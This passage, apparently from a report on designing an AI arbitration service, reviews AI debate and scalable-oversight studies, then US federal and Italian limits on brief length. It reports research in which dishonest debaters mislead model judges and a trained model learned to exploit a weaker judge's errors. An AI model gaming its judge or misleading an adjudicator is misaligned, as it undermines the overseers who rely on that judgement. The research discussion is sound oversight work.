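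The comparison with consultancy matters when one party stays silent. Khan and colleagues found that judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as consultants did. If the owner misses its deadline and the arbitration goes ahead, the model receives only the contractor's submission, and a skilful one is then more likely to mislead it than if the owner had responded.

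Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested debate on nine sets of questions, including mathematics, logic and images. The debaters took simultaneous turns over three rounds, and the researchers asked them to keep to 150 words. Debate beat consultancy on all the tasks. Its effect compared with a judge answering alone depended on whether the debaters had information that the judge lacked. When judges could not see the source text, debate helped all but the weakest. On text questions with nothing hidden, it helped GPT-3.5 slightly, made no clear difference to Gemini Pro 1.0, and made the weakest and strongest judges less accurate.

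Results for newer model judges are also mixed. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate little-known scientific and technological developments in three simultaneous turns of 100 words. Human judges improved from 41% to 58%, which is not far above guessing. GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, though that drop could be chance. The judges had no source text or quotation checker, so they had to rely on the debaters' claims and their own prior knowledge.

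### Longer turns and more rounds

Khan and colleagues introduced a strict word limit because they couldn't tell whether a new prompt had made the arguments better or only longer. When they asked debaters for 100, 200 or 300 words, the longer arguments won more often. In the main experiments they asked for 100 words and discarded anything shorter than 70 or longer than 150. This rule is stricter than a cap because it also sets a minimum, and it comes close to enforcing equal length.

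The length test measured which arguments won, not whether the judge was right more often, so it is evidence of a length preference but does not support any particular limit. The other experiments used limits of 100, 150 or 200 words, but with different questions and judges, so comparing them does not show which limit works best.

There is better evidence about the number of rounds. Khan and colleagues ran debates of up to six rounds and found that model judges were most accurate after one or two. GPT-3.5-Turbo became significantly less accurate after the second round, while GPT-4-Turbo stayed accurate. Kenton and colleagues found no significant difference between giving each debater one turn and giving each three. This may be because the opening arguments already contain enough to answer the question, as Kenton's team suggests for the science-fiction stories.

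Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested the value of replies more directly. One model proposes a solution to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, and another, the critic, agrees or disagrees with it. The judge sees the problem and the solution and decides whether the solution is correct. In three of five pairings of debaters and judges, adding the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points compared with a proposer defending itself alone. (The score, macro-F1, gives equal weight to performance on correct and incorrect solutions.) Most of the improvement came from judges accepting fewer wrong solutions. Removing the later rebuttals made no measurable difference, so a single critique gave most of the benefit.

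In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at spotting wrong answers, and the judge checked claims much less often with a critic present. It summarised the critic's disagreement when it should have tested it. Because they had only five pairings, Elasky and colleagues present their explanation as a hypothesis. An operator can still check in trial runs whether the model opens the exhibits when the parties disagree or only reports the disagreement.

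A dispute can need more than a claim and an answer. In Elasky and colleagues' format, the proposer makes all the claims and the critic responds to them. In the building dispute, however, the owner's answer contains twelve new allegations, and the contractor's reply is the first criticism of any of them. The evidence therefore supports a rule that each allegation gets one answer, which can require unequal numbers of turns. It gives little reason to add more rounds after that.

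### Who gets the last word

In the debates so far, both sides wrote at the same time. Parties to a dispute usually take turns, so the second speaker in a round can read what the first has written.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, compared sequential and simultaneous debate. Four models debated 145 questions that have no agreed answer, such as moral dilemmas, in three turns of about 200 words, and Claude 3.5 Haiku chose the winner. When the debaters spoke in sequence, the judge significantly favoured the second speaker. In simultaneous debate, each debater can respond to two of the opponent's three turns. In sequential debate, the second speaker can respond to all three, but the first cannot respond to the second's last turn.

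Part of the effect may come from how sides were assigned. Before each sequential debate, one model chose its side and the opponent had to take the other. The models tended to choose the side they expected the judge to like, even when it contradicted their own earlier answers, and they were less persuasive when they argued against those answers. If the model that chose also spoke first, the first speaker may often have been at a disadvantage for this reason.

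Kenton and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy between simultaneous and sequential turns, but judges could still favor the second speaker in sequential debates. For example, a judge that is right 75% of the time might develop a preference for the second speaker. It might then be right 85% of the time when the second speaker has the correct answer and 65% when the first does. If each speaker has the correct answer in half the debates, the average is still 75%. Average accuracy can therefore hide a 20-point gap that disadvantages the first speaker.

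The direction of the bias may also depend on the arrangement. *HELMET*'s results likewise favour the last speaker, but *When Order Matters* (2026) describes a bias towards the first speaker among cooperating models that discuss a question in sequence, with no separate judge. An operator should therefore test its own model before concluding that the American Arbitration Association's usual order, in which the claimant replies last, helps the claimant.

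Simultaneous turns let the operator swap the two sides' arguments within each round and run the judge again, as Khan and colleagues did for every debate they gave to a model judge. Sequential turns can't be swapped this way, because a reply would appear before the argument it answers. An operator could keep the usual sequence for claims and answers, then have both parties file a short closing statement at the same time, without new evidence. The operator could swap only those statements, so any bias from the earlier order would remain. But neither party would have the last word, and the owner would not have to defend itself against a claim it had not yet read.

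### One sentence to allege, a page to refute

Equal turns can also favour the weaker case, because a false claim often takes fewer words to make than to disprove. "The contractor used an unapproved sealant on the roof joint" is ten words. To disprove it, the contractor might need about 100 words to cite the clause in the specification, the delivery note and the manufacturer's data sheet, and to explain how they fit together.

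In Khan and colleagues' format, each side has an allotment of 450 words. An owner who makes four false allegations of this kind uses 40 words and has 410 left. The contractor needs 400 words to refute them and has 50 for its own claim. A larger cap wouldn't change the ratio, since the owner could add allegations in proportion. (A later section describes a formal model of debate before a listener who can take in only a limited amount.)

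The contractor could save words by pointing out that the owner has offered no evidence. This works if the judge gives no weight to bare allegations, which depends on the model. Kenton and colleagues read 24 debates in which their strongest judge chose the wrong answer. Twelve were about logic, and in 11 of those the judge made the error itself, often after the losing debater had correctly pointed out the flaw in the opponent's argument. The other 12 were about general knowledge, and in two of those the judge was inattentive and the dishonest debater got it to focus on only part of the question. So a party can use its words on a sound refutation and still lose.

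In both 2024 experiments, debaters were on average more persuasive when they argued for the correct answer, and Khan and colleagues found that this advantage grew as the debaters became more persuasive. But developers had trained these models to be honest, and the models often conceded when assigned a wrong answer. A party with $40,000 at stake is much less likely to concede, so the experiments probably overstate the advantage of being right.

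Debaters have less refuting to do when software checks quotations. Khan and colleagues tried debates with only arguments, only quotations, and both. Judges were least accurate with arguments alone and most accurate with quotations alone, since free argument made it easier to defend the wrong answer. This suggests that operators should require a quotation from an exhibit with each factual allegation and have software check it. They should delete quotations that fail the check, because the judges sometimes believed unverified quotations despite an instruction to trust only verified ones. The opponent still needs room to argue that, for example, an inspector was wrong, because the software can confirm only that the inspection report contains the quoted sentence.

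### A flaw that neither side can find

Another way to make refuting easier is to narrow the dispute as it proceeds. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes debates between people, many of them about physics. Each debater made several claims, the opponent objected to some, and the next round dealt with a single disputed claim. This continued until the judge could decide one small point.

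In theory, such narrowing saves the judge nearly all the reading. According to *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026), a judge can settle any question that an efficient debate can decide by inspecting only some bits of the transcript, and the number needed grows with the logarithm of the input's length. If that number were exactly the base-2 logarithm, a million-bit input would require about 20 bits and a billion-bit input about 30. But the theory assumes that debaters have unlimited computing power and can always find the opponent's false step.

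Barnes and Christiano found that a dishonest debater can often construct an argument with a fatal error that neither side can locate, which they call an obfuscated argument. Suppose a contractor bills for 6,400 boards and cites 64 daily site logs, each recording a delivery of 100. The supplier's ledger shows 6,300. One log is false, but nobody knows which. Checking a log requires tracing the driver who made that day's delivery, and there is time to trace only eight drivers.

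The owner can say only that one of the logs must be wrong. The contractor can reply that the supplier's ledger also has hundreds of entries, and one of those must be wrong. The eight checks have an 8 in 64 chance, or 12.5%, of finding the false log. The other 87.5% of the time, all eight logs turn out to be accurate, exactly as they would if the contractor were right. A judge who started at 50% would then believe the contractor with probability

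0.5 × 1 / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.875) = 53%

Eight successful checks give the judge hardly any new information. A length cap does not help, because a claim like "all 64 logs are accurate" takes only five words.

Barnes and Christiano illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a very large number known not to be prime, although nobody can find its factors. A dishonest debater claims that it has no prime factor below some chosen value and none above it. One of those claims must be false, but an opponent would have to be able to factor the number to say which. Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would cause trouble in practice, because the honest and dishonest arguments look so different. In the physics debates, however, they looked alike.

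Honest arguments, like dishonest ones, can be long and depend on every step. In one example, a partly written honest argument already had about 30 steps. If each step had an independent 99% chance of being correct, all 30 would be correct 74% of the time. At 96% per step, the figure falls to 29%. To accept a long honest argument, a judge therefore has to be extremely confident about each step, and an opponent who says "there must be a mistake somewhere" is making a reasonable point.

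### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, proposed a format in which the opponent does not have to find the flaw. A version of July 2026 corrects an error in the main theorem. The two sides have different jobs:

1. The prover answers the question and divides its argument into subclaims.
2. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how likely they are to be true together.
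3. The prover picks one subclaim to examine further and can say that the estimator's probability for it is too low or too high.
4. They repeat this on the chosen subclaim until a person can judge what is left.

The prover earns points for exposing errors in the estimator's probabilities. In the final round its score is

a (v − p)

where p is the estimator's probability, v is 1 if the person finds the subclaim true and 0 if not, and a is 1 if the prover said that p was too low and −1 if it said that p was too high.

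In the boards example, the contractor is the prover and the owner is the estimator. The owner says that exactly one log is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one, so each log has a 63/64 probability of being accurate and the whole claim has a probability of zero. If the contractor picks a log and says that 63/64 is too low, it gains 1/64 when the log is accurate, which happens 63 times in 64, and loses 63/64 when the log is false. The average gain is zero, so the contractor cannot gain on average by hiding the flaw, even though the owner never finds it.

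If all 64 logs are accurate, the same reply from the contractor always gains 1/64. A difference of 1/64 between honest and dishonest provers can make a model honest over thousands of training debates, but it would be almost useless to a judge in a single arbitration.

(The example puts all 64 logs into one step to keep the arithmetic short. The estimator's computing cost rises exponentially with the number of subclaims per step, so a real system would divide them into a few groups and go through several rounds.)

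The method rests on several assumptions. The prover must know the right answers to its own subclaims, and the estimator needs somewhat more computing power than the prover. The guarantee against a dishonest prover is an average over many questions. The argument must also be stable, which means that small doubts about the subclaims cause only small doubts about the conclusion. If each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, then for some modest number ρ

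probability that the conclusion changes ≤ ρ × ε

The contractor's argument is fragile because one false log defeats it. If one randomly chosen log is always false, then ε is 1/64 and the conclusion is certain to change, so ρ is 64. A weaker claim, that the contractor delivered at least 6,000 boards, still holds with four false logs but fails with five, which lowers ρ to 64/5, or about 13.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues say ρ should be small in legal arguments, because judges combine many pieces of uncertain evidence. This seems right for a claim with three elements (a contract, finished work and an unpaid bill), where ρ is 3. It is less convincing for a bill built from hundreds of deliveries, unless the claimant can leave a margin for error, as in the claim for 6,000 boards.

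The protocol rejects a claim, even a correct one, if the prover has only a fragile argument for it. The researchers describe this as erring on the side of safety. That makes sense for training an AI system, but in a dispute it harms the person whose correct claim is rejected.

The format also drops equal turns, since one side explains and the other only assigns probabilities. Brown-Cohen and colleagues draw the general lesson that such asymmetry is valuable in debate design. A dispute service might usefully let a party reply that a long chain of records probably contains a mistake, and ask the party relying on the chain how many mistakes its claim could survive. That reply takes one sentence, so it removes some of the advantage that long arguments have under equal limits.

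### What carries over to real disputes

Debaters in the main experiments were copies of the same model, so neither had an advantage in skill. Parties to a dispute differ in skill, experience and money, and in Suttle and Lillis's appeal cases an equal word limit did not make up for the difference in skill. The experiments therefore show how well an equal format can work between matched debaters, but they are weak evidence about a dispute between a homeowner and a construction lawyer.

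Most debates also ask one question with two possible answers, but an arbitrator can award part of the invoice, accept seven defects and reject five, and deduct a different sum for each one accepted. Asking a separate yes-or-no question about each defect would make a dispute more like the experiments, although deciding the cost of a repair would still be a different task.

Khan's debates also differ from disputes in what each side can see. Both debaters had the whole story, and the quotation checker compared their quotations with that one text. In a dispute, each party holds documents that the other may not have seen, and either may leave out an email that hurts its case, which the opponent can't quote without a copy. Exchanging documents before the argument starts would solve some of this problem, and a cap on argument would then not limit the evidence.

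Parties who appear often may also learn what a particular model favors. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), researchers trained a model on mathematics problems and rewarded it according to the verdicts of a weaker, fixed judge. The model quickly learned to exploit the judge's errors when it trained alone, but the judge stayed accurate when a critic trained against the model. The researchers warn that a critic without constraints may learn to exploit the judge too.

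A construction company with fifty arbitrations a year could adapt in a similar way, but a homeowner who appears only once cannot. Equal turns do not remove this advantage. The operator could limit it by periodically changing the judge model or by testing the current one against arguments that frequent parties have started to use.

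## Word limits in the United States federal courts of appeals

The federal courts of appeals limit written arguments by word count, and the committee that set the limit fully documented how it chose the number. Lawyers in these courts get many thousands of words, compared with a few hundred for each debater in the AI experiments, and a client may lose the case if the lawyer leaves out an important argument.

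The federal courts of appeals, called circuits, review the decisions of trial courts and federal agencies. The appellant asks a court to overturn a decision, the appellee defends it, and each files a written argument called a brief. The evidence is normally already in the trial record, so the word limits apply only to argument. A committee of judges, lawyers and professors, the Advisory Committee on Appellate Rules, drafts the rules that all the circuits share.

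### From 50 pages to 14,000 words

Until 1998, a party's main brief could run to 50 pages, a limit that worked tolerably well while lawyers used typewriters. *Excerpts from relevant Committee records*, a collection of the committee's papers from the 1990s, includes testimony by printing experts that 50 typewritten pages held about 12,500 words in 1970. By 1994, they said, a computer with a proportional typeface (one in which an "i" is narrower than an "m") could fit well over 14,000 words on 50 pages without any tricks.

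The experts proposed detailed rules about type, including a minimum height of 2 millimetres for a lower-case x. Members disliked that much detail and realised that a cap on words would make most of it unnecessary, since a lawyer with a fixed number of words gains nothing from small print. They found the number harder to settle. The 1994 draft allowed 14,000 words, and the committee cut it to 12,500 the next day. After seven commentators objected that this was shorter than a traditional 50-page brief, the committee voted 7 to 1 in 1995 to restore 14,000. It also considered a limit of 90,000 characters but dropped it because some word processors counted spaces and others didn't. (The next section describes courts that do count characters.)

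In 1997 some committee members wanted 13,000 words because 14,000 was closer to the length of a professionally printed brief. The majority kept 14,000 to avoid reopening the argument. According to Colloton's *Report of Advisory Committee on Appellate Rules* (2015), Judge Frank Easterbrook, who drafted the 1998 rule, later wrote that members cared more about a simple rule that would prevent cheating than about reducing the maximum size of a brief. The 1998 change was therefore mainly meant to give every lawyer the same amount of text.

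### How many words fit on a page

In 2014 the committee proposed a limit of 12,500 words, on the ground that the 1998 rule had accidentally made briefs longer. The dispute was about how many words a 50-page brief used to hold, and each side had measurements:

| Briefs measured | Average words per page | Words in 50 pages |
|---|---|---|
| D.C. Circuit study, 1993 | about 250 | 12,500 |
| 210 random Eighth Circuit briefs, 1995–1998 | 259 | 12,950 |
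| Printed Supreme Court briefs | 280 | 14,000 |
| 15 briefs that Texas lawyers had kept from before 1998 | 294 | 14,700 |

The last row comes from a State Bar of Texas study in the Advisory Committee on Appellate Rules' *Public Hearing on Proposed Amendments to the Federal Rules of Appellate Procedure* (2015). The Texas lawyers looked for briefs close to 50 pages because the attorneys who wrote them were probably trying to fit in as much as they could. The Eighth Circuit sample was random, so it describes an ordinary brief. Both figures can be right, since an average brief had about 260 words a page and lawyers who were short of space could fit more.

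The Texas briefs ranged from 263 to 336 words a page, so under a 50-page limit one party could file 16,800 words and the other only 13,150. An operator of an AI arbitration service who set the cap in pages would give the same advantage to whichever party knew more about fonts.

The committee settled on 260 words a page, which gives 13,000 words for a main brief and 6,500 for a reply. The new limits took effect on 1 December 2016. Several members had said the history didn't persuade them either way. The Council of Appellate Lawyers, a group within the American Bar Association, thought it irrelevant, arguing in its *Comments on Proposed Amendments to the Federal Rules of Appellate Procedure* (2015) that an arithmetic mistake from 1998 was no reason to change a limit that had caused no problems since.

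### What counts, and who counts it

Headings, footnotes and quotations count towards the limit. The First Circuit's *December 1, 2016, Amendments to the Federal Rules of Appellate Procedure* (2016) lists the main items that do not:

- the cover page, tables of contents and citations, and signature block
- the corporate disclosure statement, in which a company names its owners
- any statement about oral argument
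- certificates and proof of service
- the addendum, where lawyers usually reproduce statutes and regulations

The limits also don't cover the appendix, a separate collection of documents from the trial record that may run to thousands of pages. The judges consult the appendix when a brief refers them to it. Like any cap that exempts exhibits, the federal rule would do little to reduce attention dilution in a model that reads the whole appendix.

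The lawyer who files the brief certifies its length and can rely on the word processor's count. Easterbrook expected the certificate to show the court's staff that the lawyer knew the rule and had tried to follow it. Staff can still count the words themselves if a brief looks too long.

A main brief of 30 pages or fewer needs no certificate. This exemption helps people who write by hand or on a typewriter, without letting anyone else exceed the word limit. Even at 336 words a page, the highest figure in the Texas study of federal briefs, 30 pages hold only 10,080 words. An operator could do the same by setting a page limit for scanned or handwritten filings low enough that no one would choose it to gain space.

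### Judges against lawyers

In the 2014–2015 consultation, judges mostly supported shorter briefs, while lawyers mostly opposed them. According to Colloton, who chaired the committee, supporters included the judges of the D.C. Circuit, all the active judges of the Tenth Circuit who took part, and the Department of Justice, which asked for an assurance of extra length where needed. Opponents included one judge (Easterbrook), 22 law firms or public interest groups, 10 professional associations and 21 other lawyers. National Law Review's *Circuits and Judges Weigh In On Proposed Reduction In Appellate Brief* (2015) also lists the Ninth Circuit as an opponent.

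The cut would affect a minority of briefs. The same National Law Review article reports that about 15% of Eighth Circuit briefs over 30 pages exceeded 12,500 words. The committee's figures are higher, at 23% of briefs in argued Eighth Circuit cases and 27% of all D.C. Circuit briefs. Courts are more likely to hear argument in harder cases, which could explain the difference between the two Eighth Circuit figures.

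Judges could use these numbers to argue that most lawyers already managed with less, and lawyers could use them to argue that the cut would fall on the cases that most needed the space.

The judges' main argument was about time. According to the Seventh Circuit's handbook, which a lawyer quotes in the Council's comments, judges read the briefs in six cases for each day of oral argument. If every party used its full allotment, the briefs in six ordinary appeals would total 210,000 words under the old limits and 195,000 under the new ones. At 250 words a minute, the new limits would cut reading time from 14 hours to 13. The reduction is smaller in practice because most briefs are shorter than the limit.

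A model with one of the largest context windows could process all 195,000 words at once, so in AI arbitration the argument about time applies mainly to the human who checks the draft.

Judges also thought that tight limits improve the argument. One judge on the committee said that high limits encourage lawyers to repeat their main themes in the introduction, the facts, the summary and the argument, and give them less reason to separate good issues from bad. A lawyer who supported the cut said that choosing what to omit would be hard even with 16,000 words.

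The Council's members doubted that a lower word limit would improve poor writing, and one predicted "slightly shorter bad briefs". The Washington Legal Foundation, a conservative legal group, argued in its 2015 comments on the proposed amendments to the Federal Rules of Appellate Procedure that people who file needlessly long briefs harm only themselves, because judges need not waste time on such briefs. This argument is reasonable for human judges, who can stop reading, but much weaker for a language model, which processes the whole brief and may even rate the longer of two briefs higher.

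Lawyers said that the cut would hurt most in three kinds of case:

- **Criminal appeals with several defendants.** The government often answers all the defendants in one brief. If four defendants each file 13,000 words, a government brief of the same length has 3,250 words for each of them.
- **Challenges to environmental regulations.** James Pew of the environmental law group Earthjustice testified that these cases involve many technical issues, and that the D.C. Circuit often reduces each brief to between 10,000 and 12,000 words when several challengers file. Lawyers then have to drop valid claims or argue them too briefly, and the court treats an argument made too briefly as abandoned.
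- **Commercial and bankruptcy appeals.** One lawyer told the Council that the facts alone can take up a large part of a commercial brief. A bankruptcy lawyer said that judges often need an explanation of the field before they can follow the argument.

The owner with twelve defects faces much the same choice as Earthjustice.

The minutes of the Advisory Committee on Appellate Rules (2015) record a different objection from a lawyer on the committee who had worked on *Hamdan v. Rumsfeld*, the 2006 Supreme Court case about military trials at Guantánamo Bay. He and his colleagues did not expect their argument about Hamdan's exclusion from the courtroom to prove decisive, and they would have left it out under a shorter limit. Judges can't know what they missed when a cap leads lawyers to omit an argument, so their reports that shorter briefs have given them all they need are weaker evidence than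 they seem.

Commentators also suggested alternatives to a lower cap. The National Immigration Justice Center proposed that lawyers attest to a case's complexity when they file more than 12,500 words. According to National Law Review, this might make some lawyers hesitate but could become boilerplate. Charles Bird of the American Academy of Appellate Lawyers suggested that circuits study limits that vary with the record's length and the case's complexity. A court lawyer would set each limit after consulting both sides, subject to a national minimum. Bird's approach would suit the owner better than a fixed cap, but someone would have to judge complexity before reading the arguments. It would also reward parties for lengthening the record.

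The committee cut the national limit to 13,000 words but let circuits set a higher one by local rule. A circuit can't refuse a brief that complies with the national limit, so every party is entitled to 13,000 words. The law firm Robins Kaplan reports that the Seventh, Ninth and Federal Circuits kept a limit of 14,000 words and that the Sixth and Eighth did not.

### Longer briefs and successful appeals

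Gregory Sisk and Michael Heise's *Too Many Notes?*, a study submitted to the committee, found that appellants who filed longer briefs in Ninth Circuit civil appeals won reversals more often. A reader might conclude that lowering the limit would make appellants lose more often.

The finding does not support that conclusion. According to Colloton, Sisk and Heise themselves called it "absurd" to suggest that greater length by itself could directly cause success. Case complexity could explain both the length and the reversals, because a trial with many disputed rulings gives the appellant more to write about and the trial judge more chances to make a serious mistake.

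Suppose a court hears 100 simple appeals and 100 complex ones. Appellants write 8,000 words in every simple appeal and win 10. They write 13,000 words in every complex appeal and win 30. The winning appellants' briefs then average 11,750 words and the losing appellants' briefs about 10,190, even though brief length did not affect any result.

Researchers can try to correct for this by comparing equally complex appeals, but complexity is hard to measure. The number of issues is an imperfect measure because the appellant's lawyer chooses how many to raise. The length of the trial record is also imperfect because a long trial about one simple question can produce a long record.

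The 2016 change allows a better comparison. If a shorter limit hurts appellants, their success rate should have fallen in the circuits that moved to 13,000 words relative to those that stayed at 14,000. The effect would be hard to detect, because the cut removed at most 1,000 words from a main brief and affected a minority of appeals. Each court also chose its own limit, so the difference between circuits is not random.

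Sisk and Heise's result is therefore poor evidence that human judges prefer long briefs. Researchers cannot rerun the Ninth Circuit's old cases with padded briefs, although they can run that test on a model judge.

### Leave to file a longer brief

A party that needs more than the limit can ask the court for permission, called leave. The committee's note to the 2016 rule expects courts to grant it in complex cases, for example when a party has to explain unusually voluminous background or answer several opposing briefs. Some circuits are much less welcoming:

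- The Fifth Circuit requires the motion at least 10 days before the brief is due, with a draft of the brief attached. It regards such motions "with great disfavor".
- The D.C. Circuit grants them only for "extraordinarily compelling reasons".
- The Third Circuit has discouraged them since 2012. Waldron (2016), in *Notice to Counsel*, explains that the court kept that order after the limits fell, because it already allows extra words in complex cases with many parties.

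The Fifth Circuit's requirement of a draft can also discourage lawyers from requesting extra length. One lawyer on the committee doubted that his clients would ever agree to show an opponent their brief in advance, and another agreed that the rule was a strong disincentive.

No circuit appears to publish the share of motions for extra length that it grants. Pew testified that courts hardly ever grant them, and a lawyer who practises in the Eighth and Tenth Circuits told the Council that getting leave was nearly impossible. Judges on the committee said that the Eighth and Eleventh Circuits routinely give the government extra length when it answers several criminal defendants, but Justice Department lawyers in other circuits still feared refusal.

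In the Eighth Circuit's argued cases, about 4% of briefs exceeded 14,000 words. Some of these were probably filed in cross-appeals, where one of the briefs could be as long as 16,500 words without permission, so probably fewer than 4% of briefs exceeded the limit with the court's permission. That could mean that the court refuses most requests, or that lawyers seldom ask because they expect a refusal.

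An operator that relies on granting extra words to protect complex cases should therefore make them easy to request and publish how often requests succeed. A form could ask for the number of separate issues and the extra words needed without revealing the argument to the opponent. The owner with twelve defects would only need to list them to support the request.

### Unequal allotments

The official table in the Federal Rules of Appellate Procedure gives the limit for each brief. Adding up the briefs gives each side's allotment:

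| Type of appeal | Appellant | Appellee | Appellant's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| One side appeals | 13,000 + 6,500 = 19,500 | 13,000 | 60% |
| Both sides appeal | 13,000 + 13,000 = 26,000 | 15,300 + 6,500 = 21,800 | 54% |

When only one side appeals, the appellant files two briefs and the appellee files one. The appellant is allowed 50% more words in total than the appellee and files the last brief.

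This probably reflects what each side has to do. The appellant must persuade the judges that the lower court made a mistake that justifies changing the result, whereas the appellee already has a decision in its favour. The appellee can also defend that decision on any ground in the record, including one the trial judge rejected. The appellant can't be sure which grounds the appellee will raise until the appellee files its brief, and without a reply some of them would go unanswered.

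Committee members disagreed about the length of the reply. One lawyer wanted to cut the main brief to 13,000 words but keep the reply at 7,000. Three judges said that replies were already longer than necessary. Douglas Letter of the Justice Department suggested limiting the reply to a third of a main brief. This would have helped the government, which is often the appellee in criminal cases.

A cross-appeal arises when both sides challenge the decision, for example when a contractor wins only part of an invoice and the owner thinks the contractor should have won nothing. The side that appeals first is usually the appellant. The appellee's first brief both answers that appeal and opens the appellee's own, so its limit is 15,300 words. The committee set this limit by converting the old one of 16,500 at the new rate and rounding. The appellant's second brief replies on the first appeal and responds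 to the second, and its limit is 13,000 words.

Combining the appeals reduces the reading. In two separate appeals, each party would have 19,500 words as appellant and 13,000 as appellee, or 32,500 in all. A cross-appeal gives one party 80% of that and the other 67%. The lower limits are reasonable when both appeals share the same facts, since each side can describe them once, but they are harder to justify when the appeals are about different things.

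The AI Arbitrator uses the same order of turns when there is a counterclaim, with two turns for each side. An operator that also copied the federal proportions, starting from 3,000 words for the opening submission, would give the turns these limits:

1. The contractor opens with 3,000 words.
2. The owner responds and counterclaims with about 3,530.
3. The contractor replies and responds with 3,000.
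4. The owner replies with 1,500.

Under the federal proportions, the contractor would have 6,000 words in total and the owner about 5,030, although the owner has twelve defects to prove. The proportions depend on who files first and what each brief has to answer, not on the number of issues. They are a good precedent for unequal limits but a poor formula when one side's case has many more parts.

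### Evasion

Lawyers have found a different way to cheat under each method of measuring length. Under a page limit, they change the layout. In 2014 BP filed a brief in the litigation over the Deepwater Horizon oil spill that appeared to fit the 35 pages allowed. Judge Carl Barbier, of the federal trial court in New Orleans, found that its lawyers had reduced the line spacing to slightly less than double and gained about six pages. He did not strike the brief, but warned that he might strike future ones that used similar tactics.

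Line spacing does not affect a word count, but a lawyer can still lower the count by changing what the computer recognises as a word. In *Pi-Net v. JPMorgan Chase* (2015), a patent case, the appellant's lawyer deleted spaces between words in the brief. A word processor would count "thecourterredinitsruling" as one word instead of six. The Federal Circuit dismissed the appeal because of this formatting, so Pi-Net lost its chance to overturn the judgment.

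Dismissal deters cheating, but it punishes the client for what the lawyer did. It would be far too harsh for a homeowner who has never heard of the rule and writes "roof/joint/flashing/sealant" without spaces. Software can check every submission on arrival, so an operator could return one that breaks the rule, set a short deadline for correction, and reserve dismissal for parties who break the rule again.

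Leaving out spaces to meet a word limit also hurts human readers more than models, because a judge has to work out where each word begins, while a model can often recover the meaning. A party could therefore gain more from doing this with a model adjudicator than in the Federal Circuit. Checking the token count as well as the word count would catch most such attempts.

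## Hard limits in Italian courts and domain-name disputes

Italian courts limit pleadings by the number of characters, excluding spaces. The American appellate committee considered a character limit but dropped it because word processors treated spaces differently. Under the Italian rules, a lawyer who ran words together to beat the limit, as in the *Pi-Net* brief, would gain nothing.

### Character limits and who can lift them

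Civil courts decide disputes between private parties, such as a contractor and an owner. Administrative courts, the highest of which is the Council of State, review the decisions of public bodies. The civil limits come from the Ministero della giustizia's *Decreto 7 agosto 2023, n. 110*, and the administrative ones from the Consiglio di Stato's *Decreto 22 dicembre 2016*. *Dovere di sinteticità*, a set of slides from the Turin bar association (Ordine degli Avvocati di Torino), gives the figures for both. The last column converts the character limits to English words, at about 4.9 characters per word.

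| Court | Filing | Characters | English words, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil | Opening pleadings, and those that bring in a third party | 80,000 | 16,000 |
| Civil | Later memoranda and replies | 50,000 | 10,000 |
| Civil | Written notes that replace a hearing | 10,000 | 2,000 |
| Administrative | Ordinary and public-procurement cases | 70,000 | 14,000 |
| Administrative | Special procedures, such as access to documents | 30,000 | 6,000 |
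| Administrative | Separate request for interim measures | 20,000 (10,000 in special procedures) | 4,000 (2,000) |

The count omits headings, preliminary summaries and conclusions. The Council of State held in 2020 that only the character count is binding, so page equivalents, such as 40 pages for 80,000 characters, are just a guide. It held in 2016 that the party must prove its compliance, so the judge need not reformat a document to check.

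The civil limits apply only to cases worth less than €500,000. A dispute over a €4 million invoice therefore has no limit, even if it depends on a single clause. Desiato (2026), in the law-journal commentary *Inosservanza dei limiti dimensionali degli atti processuali*, criticises this rule because a case's complexity need not depend on its value. Under the civil limit, the owner with twelve defects would have about 6,700 characters, or roughly 1,400 words, for each defect, more than five times what a 3,000-word cap would allow.

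If a party needs still more space, the two systems differ on who decides whether to exceed the limit. In a civil case, the lawyer decides, briefly explains in the pleading why the case needs it, such as its complexity or the number of parties, and adds an index and a short summary. A counterclaim also justifies reasonable extra length, so an owner who claims the cost of repairs can give that as the reason.

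In an Italian administrative case, a party that wants to exceed the length limit must ask before filing, and the court's president or a delegated judge decides. Permission extends the limit only up to a second ceiling. The panel can excuse an overlong filing afterwards, but only in exceptional cases, and the party must also explain why it did not ask in advance.

Desiato thinks the civil exception weakens the limit, since a lawyer only needs to give reasons for exceeding it. Desiato would prefer to require advance permission, as the governing body of the Italian judiciary had recommended. The civil rule at least spares the judge from assessing a case's complexity before reading the arguments.

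The Council of State has described concision as a proportion between the issues in a case and the length of the document addressing them. By that standard, 12,000 words about twelve defects may be more concise than 3,000 words about one invoice. A character count can't measure that proportion, so both systems need an exception to their limits.

### Costs, fees and unread pages

In civil cases, excess text does not invalidate a pleading, but the judge may take it into account when deciding who pays the legal costs. The Court of Cassation, Italy's highest civil court, did so in a January 2026 order. The appellant had filed about 120 pages and 200,000 characters without explaining the length. The court found the appeal inadmissible for other reasons and set the costs at the top of the official scale. Negri's newspaper report, *Justice, for the first time the Court of Cassation sanctions excessively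 long*, describes this as the court's first such penalty.

The case was worth more than €3.5 million, so by its own terms the decree did not apply. Desiato approves of the result but acknowledges that the court extended the rule by interpretation. A lawyer with a large case can therefore no longer assume that a long filing will have no consequences.

A winning party can also be penalised, by recovering less of its costs. Seven weeks after the date of the decree, a justice of the peace in Verona left a party to bear its own costs because its filing used the wrong font and line spacing, according to La Nuova Procedura Civile's *Violazione dei criteri redazionali degli atti ex dm 110/2023 (carattere ed interlinea)* (2023). The Court of Cassation still rejects appeals that it cannot understand. In 2023 it rejected a 65-page appeal about fairly simple questions because the appeal was confused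 as well as long.

Administrative courts used to have a much harsher rule. Until the end of 2024, the judge had to examine everything within the limit, and a party could not appeal because the judge had ignored the rest. The law did not settle whether the judge could still read the excess, and the courts disagreed:

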